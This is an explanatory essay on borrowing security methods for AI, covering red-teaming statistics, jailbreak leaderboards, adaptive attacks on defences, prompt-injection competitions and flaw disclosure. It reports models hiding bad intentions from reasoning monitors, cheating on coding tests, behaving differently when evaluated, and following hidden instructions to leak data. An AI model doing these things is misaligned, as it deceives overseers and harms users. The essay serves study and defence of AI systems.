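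Lemieux and Abouzeid compared theories of crime with 18 documented incidents involving AI agents, and found nothing that matched classical deterrence, in which people refrain from offending because they expect to be punished. The closest match was restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its visible reasoning. The model learned to hide the intentions and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't claim that the cause is the same as in people, but the practical danger is similar, because the penalty can remove the warning sign without stopping the misbehaviour.

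The threat of being caught also had uncertain effects. US agencies must display banners telling employees that their network activity is being monitored. Ozer and Nti gave half of the agents in their programming tasks a similar notice, which said that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Across five models, the notice lowered the odds of cheating by about 40 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

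The notice's effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97 per cent of attempts without the notice and 75 per cent with it, while DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed. Two Claude models never cheated. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 with it. These breakdowns were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the planned test. A company that wants to rely on such a notice would have to test it on its own model first.

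### Many copies of one employee

A company can run a thousand copies of the same agent at once. If each copy of the payroll company's agent makes fifty repairs a day, and one repair in ten thousand does serious damage, the company should expect five damaging repairs a day. One engineer with the same workload and error rate would cause one every 200 working days.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that internally deployed AI systems combine the difficulties of insider and outsider threats. They have an insider's broad access and can act on a scale that may overwhelm security methods reliant on human labour. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that human insiders have limited attention, while agents can coordinate many tasks at once.

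Copies also weaken the traditional safeguard of a second reviewer. Two engineers are unlikely to share every blind spot, but if one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, the flaw that caused a mistake in the change may also keep the reviewer from noticing it. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which helps only if those models fail in different ways.

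A company can test a model more thoroughly than an employer can test a job applicant. It can present the model with the same temptation a thousand times and erase its memory after each attempt. Martin and Mercer think a full evaluation might take as little as a day. However, the result applies only to the version tested, and they warn that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true by definition, because the survey applies the term only to agents that behave correctly under evaluation and diverge afterwards. The claim doesn't establish how common such agents are, or whether a better test would expose one, but it is still a good reason to keep monitoring an agent that has passed its tests.

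### Who has to prevent the harm

An organisation can dismiss or prosecute an employee who steals from it. Martin and Mercer find no agreement on whether an AI system could be accountable in any meaningful sense, or on who should be accountable in its place. Organisations can work on prevention before these questions are settled. Lemieux and Abouzeid use routine activity theory, which explains crime as the result of a likely offender meeting a suitable target when no capable guardian is present. They think it applies to AI better than most theories because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the offender's motive.

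The theory assigns duties by position. A handler controls the offender, a guardian protects the target and a place manager controls the setting. At the payroll company, the handlers would be the model's developer and the engineer who instructs the agent. The guardian would be whoever protects the salary database, and the place manager would be whoever runs the servers. The agent would have no duty of its own, because it controls none of these conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid keep this division separate from blame and legal liability. They also note that they studied only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so the comparison cannot test the theories.

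One of the duties is to give an agent an acceptable alternative when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. Exploratory results from Ozer and Nti fit this. In a short instruction added to their programming tasks, they told the models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The payroll company could likewise tell its agent to leave an error unrepaired and explain why.

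## The case against borrowing from security

Cyber red teams imitate an attacker, and insider-risk officers watch for misuse of access. Critics of applying these methods to AI point out that an AI system can do serious harm even when nobody attacks it and it stays within its permissions. Some also doubt that tests on a model reveal much about harm in the world, or that lessons from handwritten software apply to systems that learn.

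### Hazards and threats

Safety engineers, who assess systems such as aircraft and railway signals, have their own methods for deciding whether to trust a system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that these methods suit AI better than security's threat models do when the main concern is the harm a system causes. She defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, which often include an adversary, from harming the system.

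A threat is an event that could expose a system's information, corrupt it or block access to it. A hazard is a condition that can lead the system to cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Safety engineers rate the risk from each hazard by its probability and severity.

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to sort arriving patients, and nobody attacks the model. It uses the nurse's notes and the patient's pulse and blood pressure to place each patient in the queue. The hospital trained it on ten years of records and specified that it should assign the same priority that experienced nurses did.

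A threat analyst would list a gang that might lock the hospital's computers for ransom, a thief who wants medical records, and a patient who exaggerates his pain to be seen sooner. The hospital could protect itself against all three, hire testers who try to break in and fail, and find nothing unusual in its logs.

A hazard analyst would start from a harm, such as a patient with a heart attack waiting too long, and work out how it could happen. Most heart attack patients in the training records arrived with chest pain. A woman having a heart attack arrives with nausea and tiredness, and the model places her behind two patients with sprained wrists. The model has met its specification, because the nurses in the records often missed such cases too.

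Khlaaf gives a similar example, a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin. She rates the hazard's severity as "critical", on a scale from minor to catastrophic, and its frequency as "probable", on a scale from improbable to frequent.

The hospital's analyst might rate the delayed heart attack as catastrophic in severity and occasional in likelihood. The hospital could then give every adult with unexplained nausea a heart trace, wherever the model places them, and have a nurse re-examine anyone who has waited thirty minutes. The analyst would rate the hazard again and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk was left.

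The ratings hold only for a particular setting. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car should work, such as a motorway in clear weather. The hospital's domain might be adult patients in one city, with a nurse present. A children's hospital would need a new analysis. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle for every kind of journey. Khlaaf thinks a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each use.

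She also objects to AI developers who equate safety with alignment, the match between a system's goals and human values. Engineers treat what people want from a system as a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone, as the triage model did. The model's mistake also fits awkwardly into an insider-risk programme, even one that covers accidental harm, because the model used its access as the hospital intended.

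Threat models still have a place in this approach. An attack is one kind of hazard, so the hospital's analysis lists an attack by the ransom gang alongside the other hazards.

The frequency rating is the weak point. Engineers can count how often a valve fails, but Khlaaf concedes that nobody can yet put comparable numbers on the new and varied failures of machine learning. Formal proof and exhaustive testing don't transfer to learned behaviour either, so a rating such as "occasional" is a judgement. Khlaaf criticises security's threat scores as subjective, but her own ratings will be subjective in much the same way until someone finds a way to measure these failures.

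Most replies recommend combining the two fields. A week after Khlaaf's paper came out, Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, announced a service that uses both safety and security methods in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) also recommends combining them.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety in a particular setting "downstream". "Upstream" safety covers concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. An analysis of a hospital queue is unlikely to uncover either problem, so somebody has to look for them separately.

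### Harm depends on context

A developer that sells one model to thousands of customers can't analyse every hospital and office that will use it, so the developer tests the model on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that such tests can't answer most safety questions, because the answers depend on where and how people use the model.

The main example is phishing, where an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. The same problem arises when the owner of the email assistant wants a thousand fraudulent invoices, because an honest wholesaler might make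 an identical request.

A propagandist can likewise ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, at the point where the attack arrives. For phishing, these would be email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review a customer's past requests. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because hundreds of requests reveal more than one, and an attack that has already happened is evidence of what the customer intended.

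Narayanan and Kapoor would also change red teaming. They say that someone can always misuse a model, and they would rather have testers use it to build the most powerful attack they can, so that defenders know what to expect. Developers have little incentive to do this, because they might discover a danger they can't remove and then have to release the model knowing about it, so outside groups should lead the work.

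Much of this is compatible with existing security practice. Email scanners are security tools, and Sinha and colleagues also reject tests that cover only the model. The essay is a stronger argument against vetting a model before anyone has decided what it will be used for.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. For instance, a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children because the content is harmful however it is used. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

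O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Both sides accept exceptions, so they disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are.

The results of Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, described in the previous section, partly support each side, because both the choice of model and the wording of the instructions affected how often the models cheated.

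The phishing argument is also weaker for agents than for the chatbots of early 2024. An agent that assembles the whole message may have access to the attachment, which gives it more grounds for refusing, though a careful criminal can still add the attachment himself.

### The dispute over the security mindset

AI researchers have borrowed an attitude from computer security as well as its methods. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

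Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants the designers of advanced AI to think like this and to go further. He argues for this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist.

Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. That is one input in 10²³⁰⁰, so testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can search for one. Yudkowsky thinks the search matters more than the attacker, because any process that selects strongly for a particular outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined. A capable AI system looking for ways to reach a goal could be such a process.

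He distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper habit of removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. An ordinary paranoid might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. An attacker who finds a way to read the disk will probably get both, and hiding more keys wouldn't help much. A better designer stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one, so she no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

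The dialogue from MIRI also suggests writing the remaining assumptions as plain facts. A designer could write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses, instead of just hoping that nobody can guess the password. Fifty bits correspond to about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would succeed about once in a thousand times. The designer can then consider whether she believes both numbers.

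Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. When someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast while its programmers slept, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves it, and should use only the abilities its operator has permitted. The payroll company could likewise give its coding agent a list of allowed commands instead of banned ones. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security professional warns that designers can't add robustness to a finished system.

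Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that most fields are not like computer security, and that machine learning has strange properties. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance. They can also train a model separately on two tasks and add together the two sets of changes to its weights to get a model good at both. Rearranging the steps of an encryption scheme, by contrast, would probably produce nonsense or a serious weakness.

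Pope also thinks that training a model to have good values usually involves no opponent. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But he thinks a training method that gave a model good values 99 per cent of the time would be close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it.

He accepts that users attack models after release, and that a badly misaligned model could become an adversary itself, but he would put the effort into not creating such a model. He doesn't think a model has to withstand every attack to have good values, since extreme pain or exhaustion can make even a decent person behave badly.

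The layer-swapping evidence is less relevant than it appears because it concerns changes that engineers make without trying to cause failures, whereas Yudkowsky's kilobyte example concerns inputs that someone has searched for. A network can tolerate the engineers' changes and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The argument that training has no opponent is better, but models can find loopholes without one. GPT-5.6 rewrote its code to satisfy a faulty test when nobody was attacking it. Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on how much damage the one model in a hundred that fails could do.

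Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that Pope has the reasoning backwards. They believe advanced AI is dangerous for other reasons, including the difficulty of specifying what people want, and recommend the security mindset because of that danger.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, find the other reasons poorly supported. They complain that a later book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on vague theory, illustrated with parables and analogies. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since their critics say their work will destroy the world, but the complaint also applies to the 2017 dialogue. Hashing passwords is good advice, but only evidence from neural networks can show whether they fail in ways similar to password systems.

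### Structure for a young field

Sinha and colleagues describe a further objection to their own position, citing a 2025 article from TrojAI, an AI security company. Opponents fear that security's categories would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is changing fast, and would hold back progress.

For example, security specialists traditionally sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose the hospital had to report the delayed heart attack diagnosis on a form with only those three boxes. Nobody had read the patient's records without permission, altered them or blocked access to them, so the hospital would have to leave the form blank or tick a box that didn't fit. Either way, a regulator counting the forms would learn nothing about the missed diagnosis.

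Khlaaf warns that AI developers' loose use of terms borrowed from security, such as "red teaming", may give people a false sense of safety.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and software. They also see an advantage in adopting security practices early. The internet still relies on an insecure traffic-routing system that is too entrenched to replace. AI systems are not yet tied to insecure designs in this way, so the industry has a rare chance to agree on safer ones first.

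Their answer is persuasive about harm that attackers cause, but it doesn't address the case of the patient with nausea. The US agencies' new category for incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits suggests that security's structure can be extended, though it also confirms that it had a gap. However, the claim that security's categories stifle AI testing is still a prediction, and Sinha and colleagues mention no AI team that has suffered from them.

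### Where the views part

People who would extend security testing to AI, people who would vet models like employees, and the critics of both disagree on six practical questions.

- What do simulated attacks show? Sinha and colleagues expect them to find the weaknesses that a real attacker would use. Narayanan and Kapoor value them as early warning and don't think that they can establish that a model is safe from misuse.
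- Can developers repair the flaws that testers find? Security's reporting procedures assume that somebody can usually fix a flaw or limit the damage. Yudkowsky expects defences against particular attacks to fail when the next one comes, while Pope is more hopeful about training.
- Do models misuse the access they have? The insider comparison is most useful if they sometimes do so outside artificial tests. In 2023 Pope located the attacks in the users and not in the model.
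- Does monitoring work? Vetting a model like an employee depends on it, because the vetting may miss something. Yudkowsky doesn't want safety to depend on an operator who notices a problem in time, and the hospital's logs would have looked normal while the patient waited.
- Do certificates tell a buyer anything useful? A laboratory can check a product against its stated claims. Khlaaf would want any such claim to specify the setting of use, which the seller of a general-purpose model may not know.
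- Who should do the testing? Sinha and colleagues propose cyber red teams with added AI expertise, and Khlaaf prefers a mixture that includes safety engineers, lawyers and policy specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead, but they warn that a small group of funders can shape what outsiders look for. Government security agencies already do some of this work, and other critics object to their influence over what counts as safe.

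## What simulated attacks can and cannot establish

A successful simulated attack shows that the system has a flaw. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the testers may have tried the wrong things. How much the owner learns depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

### A thousand clean trials

Suppose the company behind the email assistant gives it 1,000 ordinary requests, such as answering a landlord, and no message goes to the wrong person. Let p be the true chance that a request ends in a misdirected message. If p is the same for every request and the outcomes are independent, the chance that n requests produce no misdirected messages is (1 − p)ⁿ.

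The company wants to know how high the failure rate p could be and still plausibly produce no failures in n trials. Statisticians usually treat a chance below 5 per cent as implausible, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which states that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

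The bound for 1,000 clean trials is 0.3 per cent. If customers then make a million requests, the result is compatible with up to 3,000 misdirected messages. The company would need about three million clean trials to support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

The bound also depends on the trials resembling later use. If every test request was in English, the 0.3 per cent figure doesn't cover customers who write in Welsh. It also doesn't cover a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

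### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by searching for the rare inputs that fail, as in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example. Suppose one in every 100,000 wordings of a hidden instruction always makes the assistant forward a bank statement. A tester who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and can then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3 per cent for random wordings. But a fraudster who finds one of these wordings can send it to every customer.

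*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers, mostly from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The researchers called an attack a universal jailbreak if the model complied with at least three quarters of 72 harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

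| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3 per cent) | 385 (77 per cent) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8 per cent) | 231 (46 per cent) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's success rate against Gemini was about 26 times that of the random attacks. Both methods succeeded most often in the same areas, so the random attacks were a reasonable guide to where each model was weak, but not to how often a skilled person would succeed.

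The rule of three, applied to the zeros in the random column, puts the share of randomly chosen attacks that work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about 0.3 per cent. With 100 million possible combinations, that would still allow up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. This figure is rough because the program spread its choices evenly across types of attack, not across all combinations. The rule gives no bound for the expert's zeros, because the expert didn't choose attacks at random.

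The automated grader missed about 24 per cent of the jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which they expect to be more effective against the best-defended models.

### Defences that passed their own tests

An adaptive attacker changes tactics to suit a particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

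Two of the defences are meant to keep a model focused on its user's request when it reads text from a third party. As few as 1 per cent of attacks from a standard fixed set succeeded against them, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The low figure was accurate for the fixed set, but repeating those same attacks would not have revealed the weakness to adaptive ones.

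Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Their results therefore don't show that the defences are useless against a fraudster who has only a few evenings to try.

Some researchers now test their own defences harder before publishing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) evaluates a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, either as plain text or as an image.

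The experts tried 42 of the 45 combinations of task and attack in a simulated bank. For the other three, the combined results count the human contribution as zero. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only the zeros could think the experts had tried those attacks and failed.

### Persistence and public competitions

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent.

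Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats a refused message word for word may fail every time, while one who learns from each refusal will improve. A fraudster can also try many victims instead of persisting with one. If he sends one message to 10,000 customers and it works 1 per cent of the time, he can expect to obtain about 100 bank statements.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AISI and leading AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with its own rules. One task was to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The prizes totalled $171,800. An AI judge assessed the submissions, and human experts could review its decisions on appeal.

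The participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4 per cent) succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and did so at least once for each target behaviour.

Attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of sessions, each of which could include several attempts. The rate was 5.7 per cent when participants wrote to the agent directly and 27.1 per cent when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. For the email assistant, the stranger's newsletter is therefore a bigger worry than a direct request from a dishonest owner.

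The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. After one attempt per target behaviour, the models had broken their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. After ten attempts, most had failed on nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so a beginner would succeed less often. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

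The 3.4 per cent figure is an average across beginners and experts and across weak and strong models, so it isn't the failure rate of any particular agent. The prizes also rewarded people for the number of successful attacks. The finding that every model failed doesn't depend on that average.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later competition on the same platform, again with UK AISI sponsorship. Using only hidden instructions, 464 people attacked 13 models, including newer ones from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2 per cent. The similar rate doesn't show that defences had stayed the same, because the participants, tasks and models were different.

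### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They are not hostile to red teaming, and Anusha Sinha later led the paper that argues for extending cyber red teaming to AI.

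They studied 104 research papers and six exercises. Five of the exercises each tested one company's system: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models on 21 topics, from hacking to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

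The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. About 42 per cent of submissions counted as successes, but this rate is weak evidence of how often a model fails, because participants were trying to make the models fail and chose which conversations to submit.

Feffer and colleagues found little consistency among the six exercises. Some testers investigated a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for any "harmful" behaviour. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get, which could leave harder topics untested.

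The reports were also uneven. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of what the exercise cost. Readers often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. All six exercises found problems, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. A company's own testers may have an interest in the model's release, and outside testers often have no power to stop it.

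Feffer and colleagues concede that they could judge only what companies had disclosed. They report that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They call red teaming necessary but perhaps insufficient, and propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model they tested, how much risk they would accept and who is responsible for fixing problems.

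Parts of the criticism are now out of date. Timm and colleagues give the model versions, the weeks of testing, the threshold for success and the grader's error rates. Developers have also withheld models. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. However, that decision was about the model's capabilities, not a red team's success in getting past its safeguards.

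DEF CON's organisers also changed their approach in a follow-up event, asking participants to find major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

### Raising the attacker's cost

The main reply to critics of red teaming is that it is useful even though it can't prove that a system has no flaws. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft up to October 2024. They call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make an attack require more resources, ideally well beyond the value of what the attacker would gain.

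They advise developers to assume that a language model may produce any output at all when it reads text from an untrusted source, and to use other parts of the system to limit the damage, as the email assistant's "approve" button does.

The Microsoft team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one product, the only reported problem was outdated video software that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the software and isolated it from the network. This supports Sinha and colleagues' view that AI red teams should also look for ordinary software flaws.

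The team also looks for harm that occurs without an attacker, which addresses part of the safety engineers' complaint. In one operation, the testers ran prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" through an image generator 50 times each and recorded the gender of the people in the pictures. In another, they posed as users in emotional distress.

Microsoft's account of its own work describes five cases in detail but doesn't report how many products failed or how much harder they became to attack. Evidence that attacks have become harder has to come from other sources.

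A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is about a 40-fold increase, although every system tested remained vulnerable.

The improvement is uneven. Davies (2025), who leads a red team at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The Indian Express reports that in 2026 his team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These times are for specialists with their own tools, and a beginner might take much longer or give up.

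FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who already had its toolkit and tried random combinations would spend an average of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that this figure, a statistical lower bound, is "not a certificate of safety".

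A cost of $14,000 would probably put off a fraudster who wants a few bank statements, but not a well-funded group that wants a weapon. The first person to find a universal jailbreak can also share it, and everyone else then pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

How much a model's defenses protect people also depends on whether the attacker can switch to another model. A fraudster who wants one customer's bank statements has to attack the assistant that customer uses, so making it harder to break protects the customer directly. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use any capable model, so he only has to break the one with the weakest defenses.

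## Whether AI flaws can be reported and repaired like software flaws

The imagined red team got the email assistant to send out a bank statement in a calendar invitation. Engineers fixed the flaw in the code, but the model still follows some instructions hidden in newsletters. The security field has a routine for reporting and repairing flaws in code, and specialists disagree about whether the same routine can work for flaws in a model.

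### The life of a software flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's login software accepts any password longer than 500 characters. She tells the software's vendor privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before she makes it public, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The vendor confirms the flaw by entering a long password. The flaw receives a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by MITRE, a US nonprofit. A programmer adds a check on the password's length, the vendor publishes the flaw together with the fix, and customers install the update.

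*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes several institutions that support this routine. Some software organisations can assign CVE numbers for their own products, and MITRE handles disputes. The US National Vulnerability Database adds the product's standard name, the type of weakness and a severity score, so customers can check whether they have the product and how urgently they should act. The CVE catalogue began in 1999, and these additions came in the mid-2000s.

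### The same steps for a model

Suppose the researcher reports that the assistant followed instructions in a newsletter. The vendor sends the same newsletter twenty times, and the assistant follows the instructions twice. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so the vendor has to decide whether this is a flaw or part of the normal error rate. Cattell and colleagues compare it to a spam filter. The vendor learns very little from one missed email, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once, and the cases in between need individual judgement.

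The next step, a CVE number, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The newsletter attack qualifies because it leaks a bank statement. An assistant that wrote ruder replies to people with foreign names would have a serious flaw, but not one that fits this definition. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues noted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, not counting those for ordinary software that AI developers use. CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosure, published a note about a method of evading Cylance's malware detector, but the method received no CVE number.

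Customers of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using. Once the vendor changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw found in the earlier version.

Flaws like the assistant's are even harder to repair. The programmer could correct the login software with one check, but no single line of code makes the assistant follow instructions in newsletters. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose. Retraining adjusts numbers that also affect the model's other behaviour, so an assistant retrained to ignore strangers' instructions might also start ignoring some of its owner's.

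The developer also needs many trials to check the repair. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent, but only for the newsletter that the engineers tested. The flaw may also return in a later version of the model, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and retest them periodically.

If the developer has no remedy for a flaw, publishing it helps attackers as well as customers. Sinha and colleagues expect that such flaws may need coordination among more organisations and longer periods of secrecy, especially when the model's weights are public.

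The final step, the update, can be easier for AI than for ordinary software. The developer of a hosted model changes it once, and every customer gets the new version. If the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. People install most security updates to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to replace a version that provides it.

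### One flaw in several companies' models

Rival models can have the same flaw even though their developers share no code. Researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

Cattell and colleagues describe the research as Google's. If Google's own researchers had already found the flaw, the company needed someone to check its new models for it, rather than a report from a competitor.

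*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants every affected company to know usually has to tell each one herself.

Reporting a flaw to several organizations means filling in a different form each time. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one of MITRE's has 53. Most of the forms ask for the model's name but have no standard field for its version, or for whether the reporter used it through a website or inside another product. Developers say they need these details to repair a flaw. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports.

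### Flaws that nobody can fix

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade, but Sinha and colleagues report little progress on preventing them in image classifiers.

Security specialists already live with a few flaws of this kind. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next. This guessing can expose secret data, and specialists regard the class as unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, the internet's entrenched system for routing traffic, has no built-in check that the routes networks exchange are correct. The industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out, and adds layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

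The comparison shows that a system can remain usable even when one of its flaws has no cure. But the layers may protect the email assistant less well, because a stranger can attack it by sending a newsletter, whereas an attacker exploiting Spectre generally has to get a program running on the victim's computer.

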